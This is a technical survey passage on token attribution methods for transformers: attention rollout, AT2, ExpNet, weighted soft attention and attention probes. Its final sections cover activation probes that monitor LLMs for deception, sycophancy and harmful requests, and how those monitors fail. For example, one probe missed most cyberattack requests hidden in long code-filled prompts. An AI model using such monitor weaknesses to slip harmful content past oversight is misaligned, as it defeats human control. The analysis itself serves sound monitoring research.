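Attention rollout tries to trace the mixed information in the upper layers back to the original words. It averages the heads of each layer into one matrix $\bar{A}^{(\ell)}$, mixes in the identity matrix $I$ because each layer also passes its input on unchanged, and multiplies the layers together:

$$R=\tilde{A}^{(L)}\tilde{A}^{(L-1)}\cdots\tilde{A}^{(1)},\qquad \tilde{A}^{(\ell)}=\tfrac{1}{2}\bar{A}^{(\ell)}+\tfrac{1}{2}I$$

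The classification token's row of $R$ then provides the scores.

In *A Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of Explainability in Media Bias Detection*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared rollout with the last layer's weights on news sentences in which experts had marked the biased words. The average biased sentence has fewer than two marked tokens. On RoBERTa-base, the classification token's attention in the last layer had a ROC-AUC of 0.49, which is no better than chance. Rollout had 0.43, and gradient-weighted attention from the last layer had 0.69. On RoBERTa-large and two sizes of BERT, rollout and plain last-layer attention scored between 0.47 and 0.55, and gradient-weighted attention scored between 0.58 and 0.62.

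Chen and colleagues print the rollout product in the opposite order, starting with the first layer. With rows defined as above, that order doesn't trace the classification token's information back to the words. If their code uses the same order, rollout's poor scores may be due to the order rather than the method.

Training the models to put the last layer's attention on the words that the experts had marked didn't reliably turn that layer's weights into good word scores. It raised the weights' ROC-AUC to 0.58 on RoBERTa-base but lowered it on both BERT models.

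Averaging over heads can hide a specialised head. Suppose one of the 144 heads gives "may" a weight of 0.9 in a sentence of 25 tokens, while the other 143 spread their attention evenly and give it 0.04. The average is 0.046, barely above that of any other word. Taking the maximum over heads would preserve the 0.9, but it would also preserve high weights from heads that have nothing to do with the task. Chen and colleagues note that raw attention often favours function words and punctuation.

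The remaining option is to choose one head. *RCStat* (2025) ranks heads by a statistical score and gives an example of how much heads in the same layer of a language model can differ. The best head focused on the tokens with the correct number. The average of all heads in the layer also highlighted several unrelated tokens, and the worst head highlighted mostly irrelevant ones.

### Picking the best of 144 heads

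Bujel and colleagues used the single head with the highest MAP on the development set, a set of sentences kept apart from both training and testing, to see how well attention heads can do at best. The classifier learns from sentence labels alone, but computing MAP requires gold token labels, so someone without them couldn't choose the head this way.

Choosing the head with the highest measured MAP also favours heads that scored well by chance. Each head's measured MAP is its true MAP plus an error that depends on the sentences in the sample, and the chosen head's error is likely to be positive.

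For a rough estimate of this effect, suppose that average precision varies between sentences with a standard deviation of 0.3, and that all 144 heads are equally good with independent errors. The best-scoring head would look about 0.05 better than it is if chosen from 250 labelled sentences, and 0.16 better if chosen from 25. Real heads differ in quality and their errors are correlated, so the effect is probably smaller, but it is still a good reason against choosing a head from a few dozen sentences or reporting its score on the sentences used to choose it. Bujel and colleagues report results on separate test sentences, so luck in the selection doesn't inflate their figures.

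A more serious concern is that the search selects the head that agrees best with the annotators, whether or not that head influences the label. Some heads specialise in syntax, and a head that attends to a certain kind of verb could agree well with hedge annotations because many hedges are verbs. The search would select it even if the classifier got its evidence elsewhere.

### Sentences without evidence

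One test sentence states that Th2 cells "have been shown to mediate allergic diseases". It contains no hedge, and LIME gave every word in it a score of 0.00, but the selected attention head gave "shown" 0.67. In the hedged sentence about Th17 cells, the same attention head method gave "seems" 0.37 and "may" 0.17.

No single threshold works for both sentences, because any threshold low enough to find either hedge also wrongly highlights "shown". Bujel and colleagues' tuned threshold for this dataset, 0.32, finds "seems" but misses "may" and highlights "shown". This problem doesn't lower MAP, because the two hedges rank first and second in their own sentence and a sentence without gold tokens presumably doesn't count.

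Bujel and colleagues suspect that the cause is the rule that attention weights sum to one. A head computes its weights from scores for how well a query matches each key, and adding the same amount to every score leaves the weights unchanged. Scores of −5, −5 and −3 give weights of about 0.11, 0.11 and 0.79, and so do scores of 2, 2 and 4. A token that matches badly still gets a high weight if the others match even worse, so the weights can't show that no token matched well.

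But this rule can't fully explain why most of the attention went to "shown". The head could have spread its attention evenly over the 25 tokens, giving each about 0.04, or put it on special tokens such as the classification token. The printed scores for this sentence add up to only 0.86, so some of the attention probably did go to special tokens. The high score of "shown" must also depend on what the head learned in training. If it learned to give main verbs more attention, that would explain the high scores of both "shown" and "seems", though two sentences are too few to tell.

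The same rule limits how many tokens can be positive. At a threshold of 0.32, a sentence can have at most three positive tokens, however many hedges it contains. The tuned threshold for the learner essays in FCE is 0.08, which allows twelve. Scores also tend to shrink in longer sentences, since the average score is one divided by the number of tokens. In the long FCE sentence where LIME's scores were all zero, the head gave 0.29 to "provide" but only 0.01 to the misspelling "shutel" and 0.05 to "efect".

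Attention weights are never negative, so unlike LIME's scores, they can't show that a word counts against the label. A token with a high weight can also have little effect, because the head multiplies the weight by the token's value vector, which may be close to zero.

These limits are part of a long-running debate over whether attention can explain a model's decisions. They apply most directly to raw attention weights, and a learned combination of heads can avoid some of them.

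### Learning the combination from ablations

Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, introduced AT2, which gives each attention head its own coefficient. They developed it to find which parts of the input led a language model to generate a particular passage. AT2 learns the coefficients from ablations (removing parts of the input and measuring how the output changes), so no human has to mark any tokens.

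Let $Y$ be the generated passage and $s$ a part of the input, such as a token or a sentence. AT2 first computes how much attention each head $h$ in layer $\ell$ pays to $s$ while the model writes $Y$. It then adds up these amounts, each multiplied by the coefficient $\theta_{\ell h}$ of that head:

$$\tau(s)=\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\theta_{\ell h}\,a_{\ell h}(s),\qquad a_{\ell h}(s)=\frac{1}{|Y|}\sum_{j\in Y}\sum_{i\in s}A^{(\ell h)}_{ji}$$

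If all coefficients are equal, this is plain averaging. A head with a coefficient of zero has no effect on the scores, and a head with a negative coefficient lowers the scores of the tokens it attends to.

Training works as follows:

1. Take 2,000 example inputs and let the model write its responses.
2. For each example, make 32 ablated copies. Each token has a 50% chance of being removed, independently of the others.
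3. For each copy, measure the probability that the model would write the original passage.
4. Predict the effect of each ablation by adding up the scores $\tau$ of the tokens that remain.
5. Adjust the coefficients, starting from equal values, so that the predictions correlate as closely as possible with the measured probabilities on a logit scale.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues remove a token by blocking all attention to it in every layer. This avoids LIME's need for a placeholder, although an input with half its tokens blocked is still unlike anything in normal use.

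AT2's procedure closely resembles LIME's, but it learns one coefficient per attention head instead of one per word. LIME's coefficients apply only to the sentence being explained, while AT2 can reuse its coefficients for every new text without further ablations.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues used two measures of accuracy, both of them tests of faithfulness. The top-k drop removes the $k$ highest-scoring parts and records how far the log-probability of the passage falls:

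$$\text{top-}k\text{ drop}=\log p(Y\mid X)-\log p(Y\mid X\text{ without the top }k)$$

They set $k$ to 5. In natural logarithms, a drop of 2.3 means that the passage became ten times less likely.

The linear datamodeling score tests all the scores instead of just the highest. For each of many random ablations, the predicted effect is the sum of the scores of the parts that remain. The linear datamodeling score is the rank correlation between these predictions and the measured probabilities. It is 1 if the predictions put the ablations in exactly the right order and around 0 if the scores are uninformative.

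The tests of AT2 covered two kinds of task, with 400 examples from each dataset. In the first, Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini answered questions about documents or summarised them, using CNN DailyMail, Hotpot QA, Natural Questions and MS MARCO. In the second, DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-7B, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, worked on DROP and Global Opinions QA, and the aim was to trace its final answer back to steps in the reasoning.

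AT2 consistently beat plain averaging and a gradient-based method. It performed about as well as the LIME-style alternative, a linear model fitted separately to each example with 32 to 256 ablations, when that model used a substantial number of ablations. This was true even on Phi-3.5-mini, where plain averaging was quite inaccurate. Coefficients learned from a general collection of instructions worked about as well as those learned from the task itself.

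In Phi-3.5-mini, the heads with the largest learned coefficients were mostly in the middle layers, while in the other two models they were spread more evenly over all layers. A fixed rule such as "use the last layer" would have discarded most of the useful heads in all three models.

Both measures favour methods that learn from ablations, so AT2's advantage over plain averaging is partly built in. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) similarly found that a top-k drop and the linear datamodeling score tend to favour methods based on removing parts of the input, and that its own measure ranked the methods quite differently. This bias matters less when comparing AT2 with the LIME-style models, which also learn from ablations. Cohen-Wang and colleagues also tested AT2 without these measures, by using its scores to discard irrelevant passages in Hotpot QA. The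 models' answers improved, and by more than with averaged attention or a LIME-style model fitted to 32 ablations.

AT2 still has some of the limits of attention weights. Cohen-Wang and colleagues note that it ignores interactions between tokens, so, like LIME, it can't show whether either of two cues is enough or both are necessary. They also note that a model that assigns almost equal probability to "cat" and "dog" as the next word will attend to evidence for both, although it outputs only one.

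Scoring tokens with attention heads also has a milder form of the sum-to-one problem. Each head's weights still sum to one, so the scores of all tokens in a text, including special tokens, add up to the same total for every text, the sum of the coefficients. The words in a text without evidence can all have low scores only if the special tokens receive the rest of this total, or if negative scores cancel positive ones.

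The method could also be applied to a sentence classifier. The label would take the place of $Y$, and the classification token's row would replace the rows of the generated tokens. RoBERTa-base would then need 144 coefficients. The experiments don't cover classifiers, so AT2's accuracy on hedges or grammatical errors is unknown. *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026) extends the idea to images, using the attention of each head to predict the effect of hiding a region.

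### Learning the combination from human marks

Mihaila (2026), in *Learning to Explain*, trained ExpNet, a network with 417 parameters, to predict which tokens a human would mark. The classifier, BERT-base, stays unchanged. For each token, ExpNet takes 24 attention weights from BERT's last layer, one in each direction between that token and the classification token for each of the 12 heads. A hidden layer of 16 units turns these into a score between 0 and 1.

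Unlike AT2, ExpNet is designed for plausibility. Its scores don't have to sum to a fixed total, so in principle every token in a text can score close to zero.

Mihaila used three tasks: sentiment in film reviews (SST-2), grammatical acceptability (CoLA) and hate speech (HateXplain). ExpNet always trained on two of them and was tested on the third, to find out whether the patterns carry over to a task for which no marks are available. A token counted as positive if its score was above 0.5. The table gives the F1 for ExpNet and some of the methods it was compared with:

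| Method | SST-2 | CoLA | HateXplain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.258 | 0.387 | 0.293 |
| LIME | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.290 |
| Last-layer attention, averaged | 0.327 | 0.353 | 0.362 |
| Best other method | 0.350 | 0.356 | 0.396 |
| ExpNet | 0.398 | 0.468 | 0.473 |

ExpNet has the highest F1 on every task, but much of its lead may come from how the study converted scores into labels. ExpNet used its own threshold, so it could highlight many words in one text and few in another. All the other methods had to highlight a fixed number of words per text: 3 on SST-2, 15 on CoLA and 9 on HateXplain.

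Highlighting 15 words per sentence made the comparison on CoLA almost meaningless, because most of its sentences are no longer than that. Several methods reached a recall of 1.000 with a precision of about 0.215, which gives an F1 of 0.354, exactly what highlighting every word would give. Fifteen was supposed to be the average number of gold words per sentence in the training data. But if 15 words cover a whole sentence and only 21.5% of words are gold, the average test sentence can have only about three gold words.

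The random baseline F1 of 0.387 for CoLA must also be wrong. Random highlighting can't do better on average than highlighting everything, so its expected F1 is at most 0.354.

The fixed numbers also fit poorly elsewhere. On HateXplain, averaged attention highlighted only half as many words as the annotators marked. Its precision was 0.541, higher than ExpNet's 0.466, but its recall was only 0.271. On SST-2, LIME was also more precise than ExpNet (0.408 against 0.285), which highlighted more than twice as many words as the annotators did. With better thresholds, some of these methods might have caught up. The ROC-AUC results, which don't depend on a threshold, support this. ExpNet came first only on SST-2, and some gradient-based methods did slightly better on the other two tasks.

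The training labels are another weak point. Only HateXplain came with human marks. For SST-2 and CoLA, Mihaila had Claude 3.5 Sonnet mark the training texts, and on SST-2 its marks agreed with human ones at an F1 of only 0.66. According to the main text, two people annotated the test sets independently, but according to the appendix, they verified a subset of marks that a language model had produced (195 of 436 texts for SST-2 and 51 of 161 for CoLA). ExpNet may therefore have been tested partly on its ability to imitate Claude. HateXplain is the cleanest test because humans marked its test texts from the start. ExpNet's F1 of 0.473 there is encouraging because, for that test, it was trained only on Claude's marks.

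The tests also leave out sentences without evidence. They use only unacceptable sentences from CoLA and only hateful or offensive posts from HateXplain. If no token scores above 0.5, ExpNet still highlights the highest-scoring one, so it would highlight something in the sentence about Th2 cells even if all its tokens scored low.

A final experiment used only some of the 24 weights. On HateXplain, the 12 weights from each token to the classification token gave an F1 of 0.503, better than the 12 in the other direction (0.484) or all 24 together (0.473). These 12 weights can't have influenced the label, because they come from the last layer, where only the classification token's own row can affect it. The result therefore doesn't support Mihaila's interpretation that offensive words directly influence the classification. The weights predict which words annotators will mark, probably because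 the vectors of offensive words have something in common, but a high score based on them is not evidence that the classifier used the word.

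## Scoring tokens with a trained soft attention layer

A soft attention layer is part of the classifier and trains with it on sentence labels, whereas AT2 and ExpNet leave the classifier unchanged and learn to score tokens from its attention heads. Rei and Søgaard designed the layer for a bidirectional LSTM, an older type of network that processes a sentence word by word in both directions. Bujel and colleagues later added it to RoBERTa, where it worked badly until they changed how it computes the attention weights.

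### From token vectors to a sentence label

The layer receives the contextual vectors $h_1,\dots,h_N$ of the $N$ tokens and works in five steps.

1. A small network turns each vector into a single number, the raw score, which can have any size and either sign:
$$u_i=w^\top\tanh(W_e h_i+b_e)+b$$
2. The sigmoid function squeezes the raw score into the range from 0 to 1. The result is the token score:
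$$s_i=\sigma(u_i)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-u_i}}$$
3. Dividing by the sum of all the scores gives the token's weight:
$$a_i=\frac{s_i}{\sum_{k=1}^{N}s_k}$$
4. The sentence vector is the weighted sum of the token vectors:
$$c=\sum_{i=1}^{N}a_i h_i$$
5. Another small network turns the sentence vector into the probability that the sentence is positive:
$$y=\sigma\left(w_y^\top\tanh(W_d c+b_d)+b_y\right)$$

Each token thus has a score $s_i$, which is used for sequence labelling, and a weight $a_i$, which determines its share of the sentence vector. The weights are computed directly from the scores, so training on sentence labels changes both.

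Attention layers usually compare each token with something outside the text, such as the part of the translation written so far in machine translation. A sentence classifier has no such outside input, so a token's raw score depends only on its own vector. Rei and Søgaard point out that this amounts to comparing every token with one fixed vector, learned in training. Raw scores from different sentences are therefore on the same scale, whereas an attention head's weights only compare tokens within one sentence.

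### Why a sigmoid replaces softmax

Most attention layers skip the token score and use the softmax function, which makes each weight proportional to $e^{u_i}$. RoBERTa's heads also use softmax. The table compares softmax with the sigmoid on two invented sentences. "Results may seem odd" has two hedge cues, and "Results were very odd" has none.

| Token | Raw score | Softmax weight | Sigmoid score | Sigmoid weight |
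|---|---|---|---|---|
| Results | −3 | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| may | 4 | 0.73 | 0.98 | 0.48 |
| seem | 3 | 0.27 | 0.95 | 0.47 |
| odd | −3 | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| | | | | |
| each word of "Results were very odd" | −3 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.25 |

With softmax, a token whose raw score is one point higher gets 2.7 times the weight, so "may" gets most of the weight and "seem" looks much less important. Rei and Søgaard consider this suitable for translation, where a word in one language often matches a single word in the other. But a sentence can contain several hedges. The sigmoid levels off near 1, so both cues can have high scores and nearly equal weights.

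Softmax gives every word in the sentence without a hedge a weight of 0.25, close to the 0.27 that "seem" has in the hedged sentence. The sigmoid weights are also 0.25, because they too sum to one, but the sigmoid scores are all 0.05, which shows that the sentence contains no evidence. Attention heads have no equivalent of these scores.

### Two extra losses set the level of the scores

Training on sentence labels alone doesn't determine how high the scores should be. Two tokens with scores of 0.9 and 0.1 have weights of 0.9 and 0.1 after normalization, and so do two tokens with scores of 0.09 and 0.01. The sentence vector and the predicted label are therefore the same, but a threshold of 0.5 would highlight a token only in the first case.

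Rei and Søgaard therefore add two losses, which are penalties that training tries to reduce. For sentence $j$ with the correct label $\tilde y_j$, either 0 or 1, they are:

$$L_{\min}=\sum_j\left(\min_i s_i\right)^2,\qquad L_{\max}=\sum_j\left(\max_i s_i-\tilde y_j\right)^2$$

$L_{\min}$ pushes the lowest score in every sentence towards 0. $L_{\max}$ pushes the highest score towards 1 in a positive sentence and towards 0 in a negative one. If the highest score is close to 0, all the others must be too. The complete loss adds both to the ordinary loss for the sentence label:

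$$L=L_{\text{sentence}}+\gamma\,(L_{\min}+L_{\max})$$

The factor $\gamma$ was 0.01 for the LSTM and 0.1 for RoBERTa.

These losses use no token labels. They are based on the assumption that a positive sentence contains both positive and negative tokens, and a negative sentence contains no positive tokens. This is true of the hedging and error datasets, except for sentences in which every token is gold.

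The assumption is false for sentiment, because a tweet labelled negative overall can still contain positive phrases. $L_{\max}$ then pushes the scores of those phrases towards 0, although annotators marked them as positive. When Rei and Søgaard tested the layer on tweets, its F1 was 30% for positive phrases and 19% for negative ones, compared with 42% and 37% for a tagger trained on token labels. On hedges, the layer reached 93% of the tagger's F1. The false assumption probably explains part of this difference, but sentiment is also harder in other ways. For example, annotators marked "have" and "SuperBowl" as positive in a tweet about Dallas, which makes sense only to someone who knows that hosting the game is good for a city.

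A high score also doesn't indicate which label a word supports. On the tweets, the classifiers for positive and negative sentiment both gave a high score to "disappointing". Rei and Søgaard explain that a negative word is useful evidence that a text is not positive. The score only controls how much of a token's vector enters the sentence vector, and that vector can move the prediction in either direction. LIME would give the word scores with opposite signs for the two classifiers.

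### Why the scores spread out on a transformer

On RoBERTa, the layer gave every word in the hedged sentence about Th17 cells a score of 0.99 and the full stop 0.00. It gave every token in the unhedged sentence about Th2 cells 0.00. The scores showed whether each sentence was hedged, but not which words made it so.

Bujel and colleagues attribute this to the transformer's own attention heads, which mix information across the sentence before the vectors reach the soft attention layer. They add that hedges such as "either … or", whose parts can be far apart, may lead the model to spread information further.

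The printed scores satisfy all three losses, so nothing in the training penalised them for being uninformative. The full stop keeps the lowest score at 0, as $L_{\min}$ requires, and the words keep the highest score near 1, as $L_{\max}$ requires. The sentence vector is then nearly a plain average of the words' vectors, which is enough to predict the label if each of those vectors encodes the label. Sentence F1 on the hedging data was 86.3%, compared with 86.7% for RoBERTa without the layer.

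In the long FCE sentence with "shutel" and "efect", the scores were slightly less uniform. All words scored between 0.52 and 0.98, and the full stop again scored 0.00. "Shutel" scored 0.96, as did the correct word "buses" after it.

### Sharpening the weights with an exponent

Weighted soft attention raises the scores to a power β before normalising them:

$$a_i=\frac{s_i^{\beta}}{\sum_{k=1}^{N}s_k^{\beta}}$$

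With β = 1, this is the original layer. Suppose a sentence has two hedge cues that score 0.9 and eighteen other words that score 0.3:

| β | Weight of each cue | Weight of each other word | Share of the two cues together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.042 | 25% |
| 2 | 0.250 | 0.028 | 50% |
| 3 | 0.375 | 0.014 | 75% |
| 4 | 0.450 | 0.006 | 90% |

In the original layer, the eighteen words make up three quarters of the sentence vector because there are so many of them. A cue's score is three times that of another word, so raising β by one triples the ratio between their weights.

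But β can't repair a classifier that is already trained. If all scores are equal, the weights are equal too, whatever the value of β. If the scores differ, β changes the weights but not the token scores or their ranking, because the token scores are the values of $s_i$ before the exponent is applied. Any improvement in the token scores must come from training with β in place.

One can see how by calculating how the sentence vector responds to a small change in a token's raw score:

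$$\frac{\partial c}{\partial u_i}=\beta\,a_i\,(1-s_i)\,(h_i-c)$$

The larger this is, the more strongly the sentence loss can affect the score. It has β as a factor, so β = 2 doubles the influence of the sentence loss relative to $L_{\min}$ and $L_{\max}$, even while all scores are still equal. Once the scores differ, the exponent also increases the effect of those differences on the sentence vector.

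The formula also helps explain why the original layer gets stuck. The last factor, $h_i-c$, is small when the token's vector resembles the sentence vector, as it will if every vector contains similar information. The factor $1-s_i$ is only 0.01 for a score of 0.99, so the sentence loss can hardly move a score that high. The exponent therefore probably has to take effect early in training. It may also change RoBERTa itself, since the whole network trains together. Bujel and colleagues intended β to make the model send its information through fewer tokens. Their experiments show that the exponent helps, but not which of these effects is responsible.

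With β = 2, "may" and "seems" both scored 0.99 in the Th17 sentence. The word "not" was a false positive at 0.94, and no other word scored above 0.21. Every token in the unhedged sentence scored 0.01 or less. Over the hedging test set, MAP rose from 20% to 91%.

The layer was less precise with errors. In the FCE sentence, it located the half containing the errors but did not separate the incorrect words from the correct ones. It scored "shutel" at 0.88 and "efect" at 0.95, but many correct words around them scored about as high, such as "they" at 0.91 and "are" at 0.90. Of the 35 tokens, 20 scored above 0.5, most of them in the second half of the sentence, where the errors are.

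Adding the layer didn't make the classifier worse at classifying sentences. Its sentence F1 was 1.1 points higher than ordinary RoBERTa's on FCE, 0.5 points higher on CoNLL 2010 and practically the same on BEA 2019.

Bujel and colleagues tried values of β from 1 to 4 on the development sets and chose 2 because it improved the token labels without harming the sentence labels. This choice relied on gold token labels, so the method wasn't entirely zero-shot. The leak is small, since they chose one of four values and used it for all three datasets. Someone with a new task and no gold token labels would have to assume that 2 is suitable there too.

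### Long documents

RoBERTa can read at most 512 tokens at once. In their 2023 study, Bujel and colleagues put weighted soft attention on Longformer, a transformer that handles longer texts because each token attends to only some of the others. They trained it on document labels and checked the token scores on four datasets:

- Two came from the same film reviews, which average 686 words. In one, the positive class was favourable reviews, and the gold tokens were passages that annotators marked as evidence of praise. In the other, the positive class was unfavourable reviews, and the gold tokens were evidence of criticism.
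- The other two consisted of essays from FCE and BEA 2019, averaging 441 and 213 words. The label was the writer's level, with weaker writers as the positive class, and the gold tokens were grammatical errors.

The layer gave most tokens a score close to 1. On the film reviews, it highlighted more than 92% of the gold tokens, but only about 4% of the tokens it highlighted were gold, roughly the same share as with random highlighting.

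Bujel and colleagues blame $L_{\min}$ and $L_{\max}$, which act only on the lowest and highest scores in a text. Two tokens are a reasonable share of a 25-token sentence, but in a long document nearly all tokens get no direct guidance. In their measurements, only 5% of tokens received any during training. This fits the set-up, since 20 passes through the data with two tokens per pass can reach at most 40 different tokens, or 6% of an average review.

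The loss for the document label reaches every token, but only weakly. In the formula above, its influence on a token is proportional to the token's weight $a_i$. The average weight is $1/N$, which is about 27 times smaller in a 686-word review than in a 25-word sentence.

**The ranked loss.** To give every token a target, Bujel and colleagues sort the tokens of a document by their current scores. The top $k$% form the group $T_j$ and the rest form the group $R_j$:

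$$L_{\text{ranked}}=\sum_j\left(\frac{1}{|T_j|}\sum_{i\in T_j}(s_i-\tilde y_j)^2+\frac{1}{|R_j|}\sum_{i\in R_j}s_i^2\right)$$

In a positive document, this loss pushes the top group towards 1 and all other tokens towards 0. In a negative document, it pushes every token towards 0. The loss averages each group separately, so the small top group counts as much as the larger group of remaining tokens.

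They set $k$ to the share of gold tokens in positive documents, so the method needs at least an estimate of that share. The ranked loss also depends on the layer's own ranking. If an irrelevant word is in the top group early on, the loss raises that word's score further whenever the document is positive. It lowers the score only when the word appears in negative documents, or when the loss for the document label moves the word out of the top group.

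Bujel and colleagues' other fix, which they call compositional soft attention, replaces Longformer with RoBERTa and processes each sentence separately. A single soft attention layer, trained with the ranked loss, then weights the tokens of all the sentences to build one document vector. A token's vector can contain information only from its own sentence, so evidence in one paragraph can't raise the scores of words in another.

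The table shows MAP for each version. The attention row uses the weights from Longformer's classification token in the last layer.

| Method | Reviews, praise | Reviews, criticism | FCE essays | BEA 2019 essays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 8.46 | 9.90 | 15.91 | 16.68 |
| Longformer, last-layer attention | 7.85 | 9.03 | 14.67 | 13.76 |
| Longformer, weighted soft attention | 7.81 | 10.59 | 16.17 | 16.38 |
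| Longformer, ranked loss added | 11.97 | 16.44 | 18.82 | 18.55 |
| RoBERTa, sentence by sentence | 26.82 | 29.78 | 19.67 | 19.44 |

Without the ranked loss, both Longformer methods did about as well as chance or worse. The ranked loss helped on all four datasets, and reading the film reviews sentence by sentence roughly doubled the MAP again. F1 on the reviews rose from 7% to 25% for praise and from 8% to 27% for criticism.

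In one unfavourable review that calls the film *Jack Frost* one of "those dumb, corny concoctions", the sentence-by-sentence model scored "corny" and "muddled", which appears later in the same sentence, at 0.99, but "dumb" at only 0.01. Weighted soft attention on Longformer scored almost every word at 0.95 or higher.

The large gain on the reviews came when information was prevented from moving between sentences, which is consistent with the idea that mixing causes the scores to spread. But the language model changed from Longformer to RoBERTa at the same time, so the gain may have come from RoBERTa producing more useful vectors.

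The results for errors are much weaker. The precision of random highlighting implies that about 15% of the tokens in the FCE essays and 12% in the BEA essays are gold, so highlighting every token would give F1 scores of 26% and 22%. No method in the study reached either score. The sentence-by-sentence model had F1 scores of 21% and 20%, although its precision was above the base rates, at 25% on FCE and 20% on BEA.

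One likely reason is that essays labelled negative usually still contain errors, since competent writers also make mistakes. $L_{\max}$ and the ranked loss are based on the assumption that negative documents contain none, so both train the model to give those errors low scores. Bujel and colleagues offer a different explanation. Their model tends to give high scores to the neighbours of a gold token, which does little harm when annotators mark whole phrases, as in the reviews, but lowers precision when they mark single words.

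Processing documents sentence by sentence also made the document labels less accurate. Compared with weighted soft attention on Longformer, document F1 fell by 1.6 and 2.7 points on the reviews, 4.7 on BEA and 8.0 on FCE. The FCE test set has only 66 documents, so the last figure is imprecise, but F1 fell on all four datasets. On single sentences, by contrast, token scores improved with no loss in classification accuracy.

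### Attention probes on frozen language models

Since 2025, researchers have put a similar layer, called an attention probe, on large language models without retraining them. A probe is a small classifier that takes a language model's internal vectors, called activations, as input while the model's parameters stay frozen. Monitoring a model with a probe, for example for signs of deception, takes little extra compute because the model computes the activations anyway. There is one vector per token but only one label per text, so a probe has to pool the vectors. The simplest way is to average them, but an attention probe learns how much weight to give each one.

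Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, credit Kantamneni and colleagues with the first version in 2025, which had one head, and Shabalin and Belrose with the extension to several. With $H$ heads, the output is

$$f=\sum_{h=1}^{H}\sum_{j=1}^{N}a_{hj}\,(v_h^\top x_j),\qquad a_{hj}=\frac{\exp(q_h^\top x_j)}{\sum_{m=1}^{N}\exp(q_h^\top x_m)}$$

Here $x_j$ is the activation of token $j$. In the version by Kramár and colleagues, a small network transforms this activation first. The learned query vector $q_h$ determines how much weight a token gets, and the learned value vector $v_h$ determines what it contributes to the label. A sigmoid turns $f$ into a probability.

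Like the soft attention layer, this method learns token weights using only labels for whole texts. It differs in three ways that affect its use for scoring tokens.

The weights come from a softmax, so, like attention head weights, they can't show that a text contains no evidence. The probe has no separate score like $s_i$ that could show this, and no counterpart to $L_{\min}$ and $L_{\max}$.

The separate value vector makes a token's contribution visible, because the output is a plain sum in which token $j$ contributes $a_{hj}(v_h^\top x_j)$ through head $h$. If one token has a weight of 0.6 and a value of −2, and another has a weight of 0.4 and a value of 3, their contributions are −1.2 and 1.2. The token with the larger weight is evidence against the label, which can't be seen from the weights alone, so weight times value is a better candidate for a token score. The soft attention layer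 has no equally simple breakdown, because a non-linear network follows its weighted sum.

RoBERTa could learn to concentrate its information in fewer tokens when trained with β = 2. The frozen model can't adapt to the probe in this way, so the probe has to use the information as the model already distributes it across tokens. In most large language models, each token attends only to earlier ones, so a high weight near the end of a text may reflect evidence from much earlier.

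### When learned weights do worse than an average

*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Bajwa and Poesio, 2026) compares pooling methods on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The probes had to detect deception, high-stakes situations and sycophancy, which here means agreeing with a user's false claim. The table shows the ROC-AUC of three probes based on logistic regression, computed over whole texts instead of tokens. The test texts differed from the training data.

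| Pooling | Deception | High stakes | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last token only | 0.571 | 0.686 | 0.847 |
| Average | 0.722 | 0.774 | 0.825 |
| Learned attention | 0.685 | 0.755 | 0.861 |

Learned attention was better than the average for sycophancy and worse for the other two. The differences are small, and the two methods' 95% confidence intervals overlap in all three columns. On texts similar to the training data, the methods were almost equal, with learned attention ahead by at most 0.004.

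Bajwa and Poesio attribute the pattern to where the evidence is in the text. The sycophantic and honest replies in their data follow the same template, such as "I believe the city of Bishkek is in Germany", and differ mainly in the final answer. Averaging dilutes that one word with a dozen that never change. Whether a situation is high-stakes depends on the whole conversation, so picking out a few tokens helps less. They cite an earlier study by McKenzie and colleagues that found both kinds of pooling among the best for this task.

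The paper shows the token weights for one sycophantic reply. The probe put 0.38 of its weight on the repeated answer, the word a person would also choose. Equal weights across the reply's roughly twelve tokens would be about 0.08 each. This is only one example, and the evidence is nearly always in the same place in this dataset, so the probe may have learned the position as much as the content.

Other work suggests that softmax weights often concentrate on too few tokens. Finke, Sreedhara and colleagues (2025), in *Parameterized Synthetic Text Generation with SimpleStories*, trained probes on small language models to recognise properties of children's stories, such as topic or style. They report that softmax pooling often put too much weight on a single token and that averaging also did poorly. The best method by far gave each token the weight $p^\top x_t/N$, where $p$ is a learned vector.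 These weights can be negative and don't have to sum to one. The paper gives no figures for this comparison. He, Sel and colleagues (2026), in *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, likewise argue that softmax-like pooling relies on a few high-scoring tokens, so specialist terms in harmless texts cause false alarms.

In very long texts, softmax weights have the opposite problem and become too diffuse. Suppose one token's query score is 8 points above every other token's. Its weight is 75% in a text of 1,000 tokens but 0.3% in a text of a million, because the small weights of the other tokens add up. Kramár and colleagues trained an attention probe on short prompts to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. It missed 10% of these requests in short prompts and 88% in very long prompts full of computer code. A probe that averaged the tokens missed 99% of the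 requests in the long prompts, so learned weights were still slightly better.

Training on long prompts reduced the misses to 1.3% but made training 22 times as expensive. Kramár and colleagues also tried other ways of pooling, and their preferred version computes the attention-weighted average separately in every window of ten tokens and takes the highest result. Trained only on short prompts, it missed 3% of the requests in long prompts. Like the sentence-by-sentence model for film reviews, it keeps distant tokens from diluting the evidence, although the language model still mixes information across the whole text.

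### No test against gold tokens

These papers measure how well attention probes classify whole texts, and none compares the probes' weights with gold tokens. Classification performance is weak evidence about the token weights. Plain soft attention on RoBERTa, for example, classified sentences almost as well as the ordinary model while giving every word the same score.

Jiao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Safety From Within*, score tokens without learned token weights. Their probe, SIREN, uses a classifier trained to detect harmful text from averaged activations. After training, they apply this classifier to each token's activations separately. They justify this by treating the label as the average of signals from the individual tokens. If the classifier were linear, the average of its token scores would equal its score for the text, but it has two or three hidden layers, so the two can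 differ. The classifier was also trained only on averages, and a single token's activations may be quite different from them.

Jiao and colleagues present these token scores only as word clouds of the 250 safest and 250 most harmful tokens. They tested how soon SIREN flagged a text as it grew, using a dataset in which people had marked where a model's reasoning became unsafe. Those marks could also serve as gold tokens for testing SIREN's token scores or an attention probe's weights.

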